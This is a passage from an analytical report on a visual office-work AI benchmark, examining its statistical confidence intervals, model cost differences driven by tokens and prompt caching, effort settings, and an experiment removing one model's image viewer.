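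These calculations treat the 200 tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool, but Google chose the sectors and experts wrote the tasks for the benchmark. The intervals therefore apply to other tasks that such experts might write in the same way, and less clearly to visual office work in general.

They may also be slightly too narrow. Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of AI testing, that related questions carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were unrelated. MKA's tasks are much less alike, but an expert who wrote several may have repeated a type of file or a style of criterion. Singh and colleagues don't say how many experts took part.

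### Comparing the models task by task

The intervals for Fable and Carbon overlap heavily: 52.9% to 60.2% for Fable and 51.1% to 57.6% for Carbon. However, this is a poor way to compare them, because both models did the same 200 tasks. A very hard task pulls both scores down and makes both intervals wider, but it tells us little about which model is better. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem with a paired bootstrap, which usually works like this:

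1. For each task, subtract Carbon's score from Fable's. This gives 200 differences, some positive and some negative.
2. Draw 200 of these differences at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some tasks come up several times and others not at all, which imitates a new set of tasks.
3. Average the differences drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. Sort the averages and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

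The published interval of −0.94 to +5.49 implies a standard error of about 1.64 points for the gap. If Google had tested the two models on separate sets of tasks, the standard error would have been √(1.85² + 1.65²), or about 2.48 points. To reduce it to 1.64 with separate sets, Google would have needed about 460 tasks per model.

Pairing helps more when models find the same tasks difficult. Miller's formula for the paired standard error is:

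paired standard error = √(A² + B² − 2 × A × B × correlation)

A and B are the two models' standard errors. With the MKA figures, the correlation between Fable's and Carbon's scores is about 0.57. The models tended to do well on the same tasks, with many exceptions. The differences in step 1 had a standard deviation of about 23 points, so one model often beat the other by a wide margin on a single task.

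Carbon led GPT-6 Astra by 4.10 points on Climb-WSR. The lead is statistically significant because both models were tested on the same tasks, which gives a paired interval of +1.00 to +7.11. If each model had been given different tasks, the margin of error would have been about 4.6 points, and the same lead would not have been significant.

Singh and colleagues give no paired interval for Overall WSR, where Fable scores 73.26% and Carbon 71.89%, a gap of 1.37 points. Rijo and other readers who compare those two numbers are therefore relying on a test of a different score. That test's conclusion probably holds for Overall WSR too. If the correlation were also 0.57, the interval would run from about −0.8 to +3.5 points, which includes zero. The correlation would have to exceed about 0.83 for the gap to be significant.

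### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

If Fable and Carbon were equally good, about 18% of such tests would still show a gap of 2.22 points or more in either direction. A result is usually called significant only if that share is below 5%, so luck can't be ruled out as the explanation for Fable's lead. This isn't evidence that the models are equally good.

Most of the interval lies on Fable's side. A true four-point lead for Fable would fit the data better than a true one-point lead for Carbon. Someone with no prior opinion about the two models could reasonably put the chance that Fable is better at these tasks at about 90%.

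Showing that two models are equal requires a different test. The researchers would choose in advance the largest gap that makes no practical difference, say three points, and then check whether the whole interval lies between −3 and +3. The published interval reaches +5.49, so MKA would fail that test. Singh and colleagues' data show only that there is no clear difference, which is not enough to support their phrase "matching top deliverable quality."

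The benchmark is also too small to detect a gap of this size reliably. Suppose Fable's true lead is exactly 2.22 points. With 200 tasks, the chance of a significant result would be only about 27%. Researchers often aim for 80%, and the number of tasks needed for that is:

tasks needed = 200 × (2.8 × standard error ÷ true gap)²

The 2.8 is the sum of the 1.96 standard errors needed for significance and another 0.84 for the 80% chance. With a standard error of 1.64 points and a gap of 2.22, MKA would need about 860 tasks. At three to eight hours each, the additional 660 tasks would take experts roughly 2,000 to 5,300 hours. If the true gap were one point, the benchmark would need about 4,200 tasks. At its current size, it has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 4.6 points, so it can tell strong models from clearly weaker ones but is too coarse to rank the leaders.

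### Are the top three models indistinguishable?

Singh and colleagues claim that the top three models are indistinguishable. They base this on comparisons of Fable 5.2 with Carbon and Carbon with Opus 5.5, but they don't report a comparison of Fable with Opus, the pair with the largest gap.

| Comparison on Climb-WSR | Gap in points | 95% interval | Where the interval comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
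| Fable 5.2 over Carbon | 2.22 | −0.94 to +5.49 | Published |
| Carbon over Opus 5.5 | 1.33 | −1.70 to +4.41 | Published |
| Fable 5.2 over Opus 5.5 | 3.55 | about +0.3 to +6.8 | Estimate |
| Carbon over GPT-6 Astra | 4.10 | +1.00 to +7.11 | Published |

Two small gaps can add up to a large one, so the other two comparisons don't settle the missing one. The estimate in the table assumes a correlation of 0.58 between Fable's and Opus's scores, in line with the other pairs. The gap would then be about 2.1 standard errors, just over the usual threshold of 1.96, and would stay above it as long as the correlation was higher than about 0.51. The correlation could well be higher than that, since two Claude models may struggle with the same tasks, but confirming this would require the task scores, which Google hasn't published.

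This result calls for caution because four models make six pairs, and testing more pairs makes it more likely that a gap will look significant by luck. The Bonferroni correction, a common adjustment for this, would raise the threshold for six pairs to about 2.64 standard errors. Fable's lead over Opus would then no longer be significant, and Carbon's lead over GPT-6 Astra, at about 2.63, would be almost exactly at the threshold. Fable's 6.32-point lead over GPT-6 Astra would still be well above it. Singh and colleagues also call that lead significant, but they don't give an interval.

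### What if Google ran the test again?

Each of the four models did each task once, and the autorater graded each result once. An agent may do the same task differently a second time, because models choose their words partly at random and a small early difference can change the rest of the work. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of work in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 out of 1 on an expense claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. In MKA, Google ran Carbon twice without its image tool on a task about a machine part, and it scored 86.2% and 78.7%.

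Singh and colleagues write that their intervals reflect the sampling of tasks "but not run-to-run agent or grader variance". This is too modest. Miller splits the uncertainty of an average into two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between tasks + average variance between runs of the same task) ÷ number of tasks

Scores from a single run already reflect both luck and real differences between tasks. If Fable was lucky on some tasks and unlucky on others, its 200 scores are more spread out, which widens the interval. The autorater's random mistakes have the same effect. But Google can't tell from one run how much of the width comes from luck and how much from real differences between tasks.

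The intervals don't account for anything that shifts many of a model's scores in the same direction. Such a shift could come from a fault at the model's provider during the test, or from an autorater that is more lenient with one model's style of report. Errors of this kind may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. If the MKA standard errors were 40% too small, even Carbon's lead over GPT-6 Astra would no longer be significant.

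Averages over many tasks vary much less between runs than scores on single tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on a coding test. On half of the 32 scenarios, the model passed the formal checks in some runs and failed in others, yet its average score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) tested six combinations of model and software ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, another coding benchmark. Each combination's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs, according to the summary in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). Over ten runs, these differences correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.7 to 2 points.

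The paper's figures give a rough upper limit on how much Carbon's results on MKA vary by chance. Google compared Carbon's Climb-WSR with and without the image tool, and the margin of error on the difference was 1.45 points. That margin includes both chance variation between runs and the tool's uneven effect, so chance variation alone must be smaller. If Google averaged three runs with the tool and two without, as its two worked examples suggest, the standard deviation of Carbon's average between single runs would be at most about 0.8 points. There is no similar figure for Fable, whose runs are much longer and might vary more.

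Repeating the runs would make the comparison more precise, but probably not by enough. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from the randomness in a model's answers. Pairing removes much of the data noise because both models are given the same tasks. It can't remove prediction noise, because the two models' answers vary independently.

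*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that about 22% of the variation in a Claude Sonnet model's scores came from differences between runs. If the same share applied to both Fable and Carbon on MKA, those differences would account for about half of the variance of the gap. Averaging three runs per task would then cut the margin of error on the gap from 3.2 points to about 2.6. Unlimited runs would cut it only to about 2.3, still slightly more than Fable's lead, so Google would need more tasks as well as more runs.

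Repeating the test would also show how consistent each model is, which matters to customers. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) describes a test of scientific images in which each model does 161 tasks three times. Carbon got 103 of them right in all three runs, two more than GPT-6 Astra. The article reports that models which solve a similar number of tasks at least once can differ a lot in how reliably they solve them. MKA's published scores can't show such differences.

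Google made three runs of each of the four older models that sorted the criteria, so it could have done the same with the four newer ones. A second run of all four newer models would have cost about $11,400 at list prices. Still, single runs are common for long office tasks. Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA and its legal benchmark once, but it runs APEX-Agents-AA, another test of professional work, three times.

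### Did Artificial Analysis get the same result independently?

Artificial Analysis gives rounded scores of 57% for Fable, 54% for Carbon and 53% for Opus 5.5. These suggest that Fable leads Carbon by three points, but the company's own article puts the lead at about two, which fits the 2.22 points Google reported.

These scores probably come from separate runs, because Artificial Analysis says it runs every task itself and its tools differ slightly from Google's. Its costs also differ slightly, but that is weaker evidence. For its main index, Artificial Analysis estimates the discount on repeated input from typical use, and if it did the same here, it could report different costs for the same runs.

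The close match in scores gives some reason to doubt that the two sets of runs were separate. If each average varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, all three would agree with Google's to the nearest point only about 4% of the time. Either the averages are steadier than that, or the two sets of results share some runs. Singh and colleagues also thank Artificial Analysis for "partnering on standardized harness evaluations", which is consistent with some sharing. Neither organisation says outright whether the runs were separate, and Artificial Analysis doesn't say how many times it ran each task.

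If the two organisations' runs were separate, it is less likely that a lucky run put Fable ahead. But both organisations used the same 200 tasks and the same grading model, GPT-6 Luna, so a second run can't show whether Fable would also lead on new tasks, or whether Luna tends to favour its work.

Newer models may already have changed the order. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published a week after the MKA launch, puts GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra on the company's main index, ahead of Carbon and behind only Fable 5.2. The article gives no MKA score for GPT-6.2 Astra, and a gain on the index doesn't guarantee one on MKA. On the company's coding index, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than its predecessor.

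### Which model is best in each sector?

These models lead the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in each sector and for each type of output file:

| Model | Sectors led | File types led |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Software and data, engineering, logistics and mapping, business, finance (shared) | PDF, Word, spreadsheet (narrowly), presentation (shared) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Education, construction | Presentation (shared) |
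| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Law and government (narrowly), finance (shared) | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Science | Image (with Carbon) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Healthcare | Image (with Argon) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | None | Text |

Twenty tasks per sector are too few to support choosing Carbon for a hospital and Fable for an engineering firm. Across the benchmark, the task-by-task differences between Fable and Carbon have a standard deviation of 23 points. If the differences between two models vary as much within a sector, the standard error of a sector gap is 23 ÷ √20, or about 5 points, and the 95% margin of error is about 10 points.

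With that much noise, the leader would change from sector to sector even if one model were slightly better at everything. If Fable were truly 2.22 points better than Carbon in all ten sectors, Carbon would still come out ahead in about three of them by chance. The leaderboard also includes many other models, which makes it more likely that an unexpected one comes first by chance.

The margin of error on a gap between the models varies by file type because the sample sizes differ. It would be about 7 points for PDFs (45 tasks) and Word documents (42 tasks), about 8 points for presentations, spreadsheets and text files, and about 15 points for images (nine tasks).

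## Why did Claude Fable 5.2 cost six times as much?

Claude Fable 5.2 cost more mainly because it worked on each task for much longer than Gemini 4 Carbon did. Its tokens also have a higher list price, but a large discount on repeated input reduces the effect of that. Singh and colleagues give these averages per task:

| Model | Cost | Minutes | Turns | Output tokens | Input tokens | Total tokens |
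|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $35.28 | 83.2 | 128.8 | 378,900 | 40.10M | 40.48M |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $5.63 | 29.2 | 46.6 | 129,500 | 6.92M | 7.05M |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $10.29 | 33.8 | 91.4 | 208,800 | 19.75M | 19.96M |
| GPT-6 Astra | $6.03 | 18.5 | 29.0 | 42,000 | 2.39M | 2.43M |

Fable used 5.74 times as many tokens as Carbon. Its average price, the total bill divided by the number of tokens, was about 87 cents per million, 9% more than Carbon's 80 cents. Multiplying 5.74 by 1.09 gives the 6.26-fold gap in cost. By this simple calculation, the number of tokens explains nearly all of the gap. Price explains more of it in the itemised bills further down, because the two models used different mixes of cheap and expensive tokens.

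### Every turn sends the conversation again

Input makes up about 99% of Fable's tokens, because Stirrup sends the model the whole conversation again on every turn.

Suppose each turn adds 5,000 tokens to the conversation. The model receives 5,000 tokens on the first turn, 10,000 on the second and 50,000 on the tenth, or 275,000 in all. After 20 turns, the total is 1.05 million. Doubling the number of turns has almost quadrupled the input. The general formula is:

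total input = tokens added per turn × turns × (turns + 1) ÷ 2

Fable took 2.76 times as many turns as Carbon and received about 2.1 times as much input per turn (roughly 311,000 tokens against 148,000), so it received 5.8 times as much input in total.

Fable's input per turn was larger mostly because its runs were longer. If the formula held exactly, Fable's conversations would have grown by about 4,800 tokens per turn and Carbon's by about 6,200. So Fable probably added less per turn than Carbon, and if it had stopped after as many turns as Carbon, it would have used only about 5.3 million input tokens. These figures are rough because the averages combine short and long tasks, and Stirrup sometimes replaces a long conversation with a summary.

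Fable produced about 2,900 tokens of output per turn and Carbon about 2,800. Much of this was reasoning, the text a model generates while working out what to do. Customers pay for reasoning as output. Fable averaged 286,800 reasoning tokens per task and Carbon averaged 76,600. This difference accounts for 84% of Fable's additional output per task.

Fable also took 54 minutes longer per task because it generated more tokens. Both models averaged about 75 output tokens per second over the whole run, including program execution time.

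Singh and colleagues don't say what Fable did with its extra turns. It may have inspected more of the drawings, checked its own reports more often, or repeated work it had already done.

### What Fable's $35.28 paid for

At $40 per million, Fable's 378,900 output tokens cost about $15.16. That leaves $20.12 for 40.1 million input tokens, or about 50 cents per million, far below the list price of $8.

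The difference comes from prompt caching. When a model processes a conversation, the provider can store the result. If the next turn begins with exactly the same text and images, the provider loads the stored result and processes only what is new. Loading stored tokens costs $0.20 per million, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, which is 97.5% less than the normal input price. Storing new tokens costs $10 per million under the cheaper of two options listed by Franzen. That is 25% more than normal input, but the first reuse saves more than the extra charge.

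Without caching, Fable's input would have cost about $321 per task and the whole task about $336. Running the benchmark once would have cost about $67,000 instead of $7,060. Long agent runs like these would make little commercial sense at such prices.

Between 93.7% and 97.7% of the input came from the cache, depending on the model. Singh and colleagues don't give the share for each model, but it can be estimated from the total cost. If all of Fable's new input went into the cache at $10 per million, about 96.9% of its input must have come from the cache. The same method gives about 93.7% for Carbon. The two bills then look roughly like this:

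| Part of the bill | Fable: tokens × price per million | Fable: cost | Carbon: tokens × price per million | Carbon: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input read from the cache | 38.87M × $0.20 | $7.77 | 6.48M × $0.20 | $1.30 |
| New input | 1.23M × $10 | $12.35 | 0.44M × $4 | $1.74 |
| Output | 0.379M × $40 | $15.16 | 0.130M × $20 | $2.59 |
| Total | | $35.28 | | $5.63 |

New input and output make up 4% of Fable's tokens but 78% of its bill. A developer could therefore save the most by making Fable reason less and open fewer files. Removing old material from the conversation would save less and could raise the cost, because changing the beginning of a conversation makes the stored version unusable.

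The average price per token is misleading. As the table shows, the two averages are close because most of the tokens are cached input, for which both companies charge $0.20 per million. But Fable's price is double Carbon's for output and two and a half times as high for new input. At Carbon's prices, Fable's work would have cost about $20.30, or 3.6 times Carbon's bill. Fable's higher prices multiply that by 1.7, so volume is the bigger factor.

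### Carbon's introductory price

Carbon was half price when Google published the benchmark. Through 30 November 2026, Google Cloud lists it at $2 per million input tokens, $0.10 per million cached input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. From 1 December, the prices are $4, $0.20 and $20. Google gave the discount as credits worth half of what a customer spent.

Singh and colleagues say only that they used list prices at the time of writing. Their figure of $5.63 per task for Carbon fits the full price, as the table above shows. At the introductory prices, Carbon would have cost that much only if about 72% of its input came from the cache, which is well outside the range they report. A customer running the same tasks in November would have paid about $2.82 each for Carbon, and Fable would have cost 12.5 times as much.

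Google used Carbon's full price in its comparison, although the promotional price would have made Carbon look cheaper. This was the better choice because the promotion ended less than three weeks after Carbon's general release. The sixfold gap is therefore a reasonable guide to what customers pay today.

The cost difference may soon change. Anthropic had just cut Fable's input and output prices by 20%, and cached input for the previous version, Fable 5.1, cost $0.25 per million tokens. At the old prices, the same Fable run would have cost about $44.

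### Fewer tokens, but a higher bill

GPT-6 Astra used about a third as many tokens as Carbon but cost 40 cents more per task. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times Carbon's full price. Astra's 42,000 output tokens cost about $2.10, which leaves $3.93 for 2.39 million input tokens. Even cached input must have cost around $1 to $1.50 per million, at least five times as much as for the other models. At Carbon's prices, Astra would have cost about $2 per task.

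Opus 5.5 has the same list prices as Carbon for input, output and cached input. It used 2.83 times as many tokens as Carbon but cost only 1.83 times as much, because an even larger share of its input, about 97.7%, came from the cache.

Token counts are therefore a poor guide to what a customer pays. They are somewhat better for comparing how much work the models did, but they exaggerate the differences because the provider doesn't process cached input from scratch.

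### Would Fable have cost less with less effort?

Developers can choose the effort setting for each of these models. Fable's settings include high, xhigh (extra high) and max. In its own MKA runs, Artificial Analysis set Fable and Opus 5.5 to max and Carbon to high. Each company decides what its settings mean, so "high" on Carbon could involve more or less work than "high" on Fable.

Singh and colleagues don't state their settings. Their cost for Fable is about 10% above Artificial Analysis' figure, so they probably used max as well. If so, $35.28 is the cost of running Fable at its most thorough setting. Artificial Analysis' article on the benchmark gives no MKA score for Fable at a lower setting, so it's unclear whether the extra spending improved the work.

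Results from other tests suggest that the last step up to max effort often improves scores very little. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task at high effort and $44.70 at max, according to Anthropic's system card, as reported by Franzen. It scored lower at max than at xhigh, where Anthropic's published score was 49.1%. At high effort, it did about as well as Opus 5.5, which scored 45.5%. Going from high to max therefore cost more than six times as much and raised Fable's score by less than four points.

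Earlier Claude models show smaller savings:

- Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the Intelligence Index at max and 65 at xhigh, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September. Max cost $3.76 per task, 38% more than xhigh. On a later version of the index, Artificial Analysis found that xhigh scored highest.
- Opus 5 averaged 103 turns at max, 91 at xhigh and 76 at high on AA-Briefcase, an office-work benchmark, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The Decoder gives the corresponding costs as $17.79, $14.26 and $10.41 per task. The three settings took the top three places in the ranking at the time.

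If high effort saved Fable as much on MKA as it saved Opus 5 on AA-Briefcase, the average task would cost about $21. If it saved as much as it did on FrontierCode, the average task would cost about $5.30, slightly less than Carbon's. That range is too wide for planning a budget, but it shows the sixfold gap may depend heavily on the effort setting.

Reducing the effort too far could make the results worse. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) describes the model as worthwhile only at high effort and less effective at medium and low. MKA's visual tasks might also benefit more from extra checking than coding does, since a second look at a drawing can reveal a missed dimension.

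High is also a more typical setting than max. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a page of technical specifications, lists high as the default for Fable 5 and 5.1. If 5.2 has the same default, a developer who keeps it won't be using the setting that came first on MKA and cost an average of $35 per task.

### The cheaper models Google left out

Artificial Analysis' costs were $31.97 for Fable and $6.29 for Carbon. The Carbon figure also seems to be based on the model's full price, since the introductory price would give less than half that amount.

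GPT-6.1 Sol came within ten points of Fable on the leaderboard but cost $1.11, about a twenty-ninth of Fable's cost and less than a fifth of Carbon's.

Artificial Analysis compares such models using a cost-performance frontier, also called a Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other model scores at least as well for less money. On a chart with cost on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis, the frontier runs along the top left edge of the points. A buyer who cares only about cost and score should pick a model on the frontier, and which one depends on the budget.

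On MKA, the frontier runs from Fable down to Carbon and then through a series of cheaper models:

- four from OpenAI: Astra and Luna from the GPT-6 series, and Sol and Terra from GPT-6.1
- Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5
- MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi.

Opus 5.5 isn't on it, because Carbon scored slightly higher and cost less. Some of the models at the bottom are very cheap. GPT-6 Luna, which is also the benchmark's grader, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to Franzen. Both prices are one eightieth of Fable's.

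Singh and colleagues' own frontier, which uses tokens instead of dollars, consists of GPT-6 Astra, Carbon and Fable. If it used their dollar figures, Astra would drop off, since it cost more than Carbon and scored lower. Astra is on Artificial Analysis' frontier, so it must have cost less than Carbon in their results. The two organisations' figures for Carbon differ by 66 cents, more than the 40-cent gap between Carbon and Astra in Google's paper, so it isn't clear which model is cheaper.

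Carbon cost the least and came second among the four models in the comparison, but it is one of the more expensive models that Artificial Analysis tested. Google's argument against Fable also applies to Carbon. Sol must have scored between about 47% and 50%, since it was within ten points of Fable and below Astra on the frontier. Carbon therefore scored roughly four to seven points higher than Sol, but costs $5.18 more per task.

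Still, the step from Sol to Carbon is much better value than the step from Carbon to Fable. Each additional point of Climb-WSR costs about $0.75 to $1.30 in the first step and more than $11 in the second, assuming Fable's lead is real.

The comparison may also be a little unfair to Sol, because Google used Sol's runs to help sort the criteria. Every criterion Sol usually failed in those runs became a climb criterion, while Carbon's failures are spread over both groups. The gap between Carbon and Sol might therefore be smaller on Overall WSR than on Climb-WSR.

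Google has since priced another model, Gemini 4 Neon, below Carbon. Neon costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a quarter less than Carbon's full price. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 18 November that Neon scored slightly higher than Carbon on its general index and cost about 17% less per task.

### When could Fable be worth the extra money?

By Google's figures, Fable costs $29.65 more per task than Carbon. Its average Overall WSR is 1.37 percentage points higher, so the extra money buys about one more met criterion in a task with 71 criteria. This lead may be due to chance, and the true difference could be zero.

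Whether that is expensive depends on the cost of fixing the detail. Franzen says buyers should count retries and human corrections as well as tokens. A person who costs an employer $60 an hour would have to save half an hour per task to make up for Fable's higher price. At $150 an hour, 12 minutes would be enough. Correcting a label takes less than that, but finding a wrong measurement in a drawing and recalculating everything that depends on it could easily take longer.

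Checking the work costs money with either model. If a professional needs an hour to review each report at $60 an hour, the total is about $95 with Fable and $66 with Carbon. Fable then costs 45% more instead of six times as much. MKA didn't measure how long people need to check or correct the models' work, so a company would have to measure this on its own files.

Serious errors can matter more than checking time. The higher price is worth paying if:

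reduction in the chance of a serious error × cost of that error > $29.65

| Cost of the error | How much Fable must lower its probability |
|---|---|
| $500 | 5.9 percentage points |
| $5,000 | 0.6 percentage points |
| $50,000 | 0.06 percentage points |

A missed defect in a construction estimate could plausibly cost $50,000, so almost any real improvement in reliability would justify Fable's higher price. For a routine staffing table, Fable would need to be far more reliable than Carbon to justify it. The published scores combine serious errors with trivial ones, so a buyer can't use them to tell which model makes fewer serious errors. Only 4.7% of the criteria have the highest weight, and Google doesn't report how the models did on those.

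The number of tasks matters too. An architect with 20 such jobs a month would pay about $590 more for Fable, which is little compared with the fees for that work. An insurer processing 10,000 a month would pay nearly $300,000 more, and could spend some of that on testing whether Fable improves the results.

Fable's additional hour may be a drawback when someone is waiting for the result, but it hardly matters when the task runs overnight. Anthropic sells a fast mode that generates output up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token. If the price of cached input also doubled, the average task would cost about $70.

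Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the company more specifically advises using Opus 5.5 at medium effort by default and moving up to Fable for the hardest technical projects in coding, finance and science. Mowshowitz mostly follows this, keeping Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks, but prefers Opus at max effort for editing. MKA's results give some support to starting with a cheaper model, though they favour Carbon over Opus.

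A company could also combine the models by giving every task to Carbon first and repeating only the unsatisfactory ones with Fable. If one task in five needed repeating, the average cost would be $12.69 per task. This approach would be cheaper than using Fable for everything unless more than about 84% of tasks needed repeating. But someone still has to recognise the unsatisfactory results, which is hard when a report looks convincing but contains a wrong number. Running Carbon twice costs $11.26 per task, and a reviewer can start by checking where the two results disagree. However, the comparison won't reveal a mistake if both runs misread the drawing in the same way.

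## Do the tasks need sight, or can code replace it?

Google built MKA on the view that most benchmarks of office work "can be solved with text alone", as Rijo, Doshi and Caine wrote in their blog post. Artificial Analysis describes the visual files in MKA as "genuinely required" for the tasks. To test this, Google took the image viewer away from Gemini 4 Carbon and ran the tasks again. Carbon's Overall WSR fell by less than five percentage points.

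### How an agent can avoid looking

An agent that can write programs has several ways to get information out of a file without viewing it:

- Text extraction copies the characters stored in a file. It works on most Word documents, spreadsheets and office PDFs, but a photograph or a plain scan has no stored characters to copy.
- Optical character recognition (OCR) finds letters and numbers in an image and turns them into text. On a floor plan, it might return "3.60 m" without showing which wall has that length.
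- Image-analysis scripts treat a picture as a grid of numbers. They can find edges, count the pixels between two lines or compare shapes.

Singh and colleagues write that today's agents habitually turn documents into text, even though the underlying models can see quite well. They attribute this to training that centres on coding.

Replacing images with OCR text can lose a lot of information. *HakushoBench* (2026), a set of questions about charts and tables in Japanese government reports, tests this on a small open model, Qwen3-VL 8B. The model answered 42.6% of the questions correctly with the original images, 28.2% with OCR text instead, and 6.1% with only the question.

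### Carbon without its image viewer

Singh and colleagues ran Carbon with and without its view_image tool. In both versions, Carbon could still run programs, use OCR and search the web. They repeated the experiment on GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, and graded both benchmarks with the same autorater. These are the changes when Carbon had no view_image, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Measure | GDPval | MKA |
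|---|---|---|
| Overall WSR, points | +0.08 (−0.62 to +0.78) | −4.58 (−5.51 to −3.65) |
| Climb-WSR, points | not applicable | −5.94 (−7.39 to −4.49) |
| Regression-WSR, points | not applicable | −1.96 |
| Turns | 0.95 times | 1.28 times |
| Output tokens | 1.05 times | 1.40 times |
| Input tokens | 0.89 times | 1.85 times |

On GDPval, Carbon scored 88.1% with the viewer and 88.2% without it. The interval is narrow enough that removing the viewer is unlikely to lower the score by even one point. This is good evidence that Carbon can do well on GDPval without seeing anything, but weak evidence about "most" benchmarks, since GDPval is the only other one on which Google made this comparison.

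The loss on MKA is clearly larger than chance would explain. Subtracting it from Carbon's published Climb-WSR gives about 48.4%, roughly two points below GPT-6 Astra with its viewer. Avoiding the pictures would also raise Carbon's average bill from $5.63 to about $9 per task, assuming the same share of input came from the cache.

Agents also use view_image to check their own pages, so some of the loss could come from layout faults that Carbon couldn't see in its reports. But GDPval tasks also require finished documents, and Carbon lost nothing on them. So most of the loss on MKA probably comes from what Carbon couldn't see in the input files.

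### A machine part and some potholes

Singh and colleagues describe two tasks in detail. In one, the agent has to decide whether a workshop can make a metal part with its equipment. The part appears only in a technical drawing saved as an image. With view_image, Carbon looked at the drawing 23 times, mostly at enlarged sections, and in all three runs it found both features that the decision depends on.

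Without the tool, Carbon wrote programs that printed the drawing as text. Some used Braille characters, each of which can represent a block of eight pixels with its dots. Other programs measured the distance between edges. Carbon then used OCR to read the dimensions written on the drawing, matched them to the measured distances and worked out how many pixels made an inch. In one of two runs, this was enough to catch both features. In the other, Carbon missed holes that were too close together and features too close to a wall.

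The other task is the road repair estimate, where the agent has to find damage that appears in photographs but not in the written log. Without view_image, Carbon used 67 of its 84 tool calls to process images. It made maps of the cracks, printed the photographs as shaded blocks of text and used code to compare them with the pictures in the damage manual. In one printout, a pothole shows up as a dark cluster of characters, but Carbon didn't recognise it. It missed the unlisted potholes in every run.

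| Average per run | Machine part, with viewer | Machine part, without | Road photographs, with viewer | Road photographs, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb-WSR | 76.3% | 63.3% | 86.7% | 14.3% |
| Overall WSR | 88.7% | 82.4% | 96.0% | 64.7% |
| Turns | 21.7 | 51.0 | 43.0 | 76.5 |
| Output tokens | 64,100 | 113,900 | 94,000 | 207,500 |
| Input tokens | 1.36M | 6.21M | 4.87M | 18.06M |

A program can find and measure the sharp lines that make up a technical drawing. But a pothole in a photograph is a patch of shading on rough asphalt, and Carbon's scripts couldn't distinguish it from the surrounding texture.

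Even so, a cost estimate that left out every unlisted pothole earned almost two thirds of the available weight.

### Why did the score fall by only six points?

Singh and colleagues concede that the loss is smaller than one might expect on a visual benchmark. They say this is because Carbon makes up for part of it "through pure persistence", by writing one workaround after another. They argue that these workarounds recover some of the score on clean drawings, at a much higher cost, but fail on photographs, medical scans and pictures of circuit boards, where they report Climb-WSR losses of 34 to 72 points.

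Losses that large can't be common. If Google calculated the interval from the differences on the 200 tasks, those differences had a standard deviation of about 10.5 points. Cantelli's inequality, a rule about how many values can lie far from their average, then sets a limit:

largest possible share of tasks = s² ÷ (s² + k²)

Here s is the standard deviation and k is about 28 points, the distance from the average loss of 5.94 points to a loss of 34. The result is 12%, so at most 24 of the 200 tasks lost 34 points or more. The road task's loss of 72 points is at the extreme end.

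Carbon's score could also have stayed up for reasons other than persistence. Many criteria don't depend on pictures, such as delivering the right type of file or adding up a column correctly. Some facts in the drawings may also appear in the text files or on the internet. Google could have separated these explanations by running a third version of the test without the visual files, much like the question-only condition in *HakushoBench*. The points Carbon still earned would be those that need no visual information, and the rest of its score without the viewer would be the part it recovered with code.

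*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that models scored 34 to 61 points lower on its basic questions when they didn't get the image. That test is far more severe than Google's, because the models lost everything in the image, while Carbon could still analyse the files with programs. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) found that agents working on websites did worse without screenshots, but the loss was usually smaller when they had other tools.

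Tools don't always make up for so much. *VisDocAgentBench* (2026) tested an agent that searches documents full of charts and layouts, removing its abilities one at a time. Removing page inspection reduced accuracy the most. Without it, the right result came first 15.8 percentage points less often when the agent searched by image, and 21.7 points less often when it searched OCR text.

The six-point loss may also understate how much MKA depends on sight. Even with view_image, Carbon missed about 46% of the climb criteria by weight. Some of these may require finer vision than Carbon has, so it would fail them with or without the tool and they would not contribute to the loss. A model with better vision could pass them with view_image and fail them without it, which would make its loss larger.

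MKA is therefore best seen as a test of visual office work by any available method. Some tasks clearly require sight, but in many others a strong, patient programmer can get most of the marks without it. This is realistic, since an engineer may also measure a drawing with software, but it means Carbon's 54% on the harder criteria doesn't measure how well it sees.

### How well do the models see?

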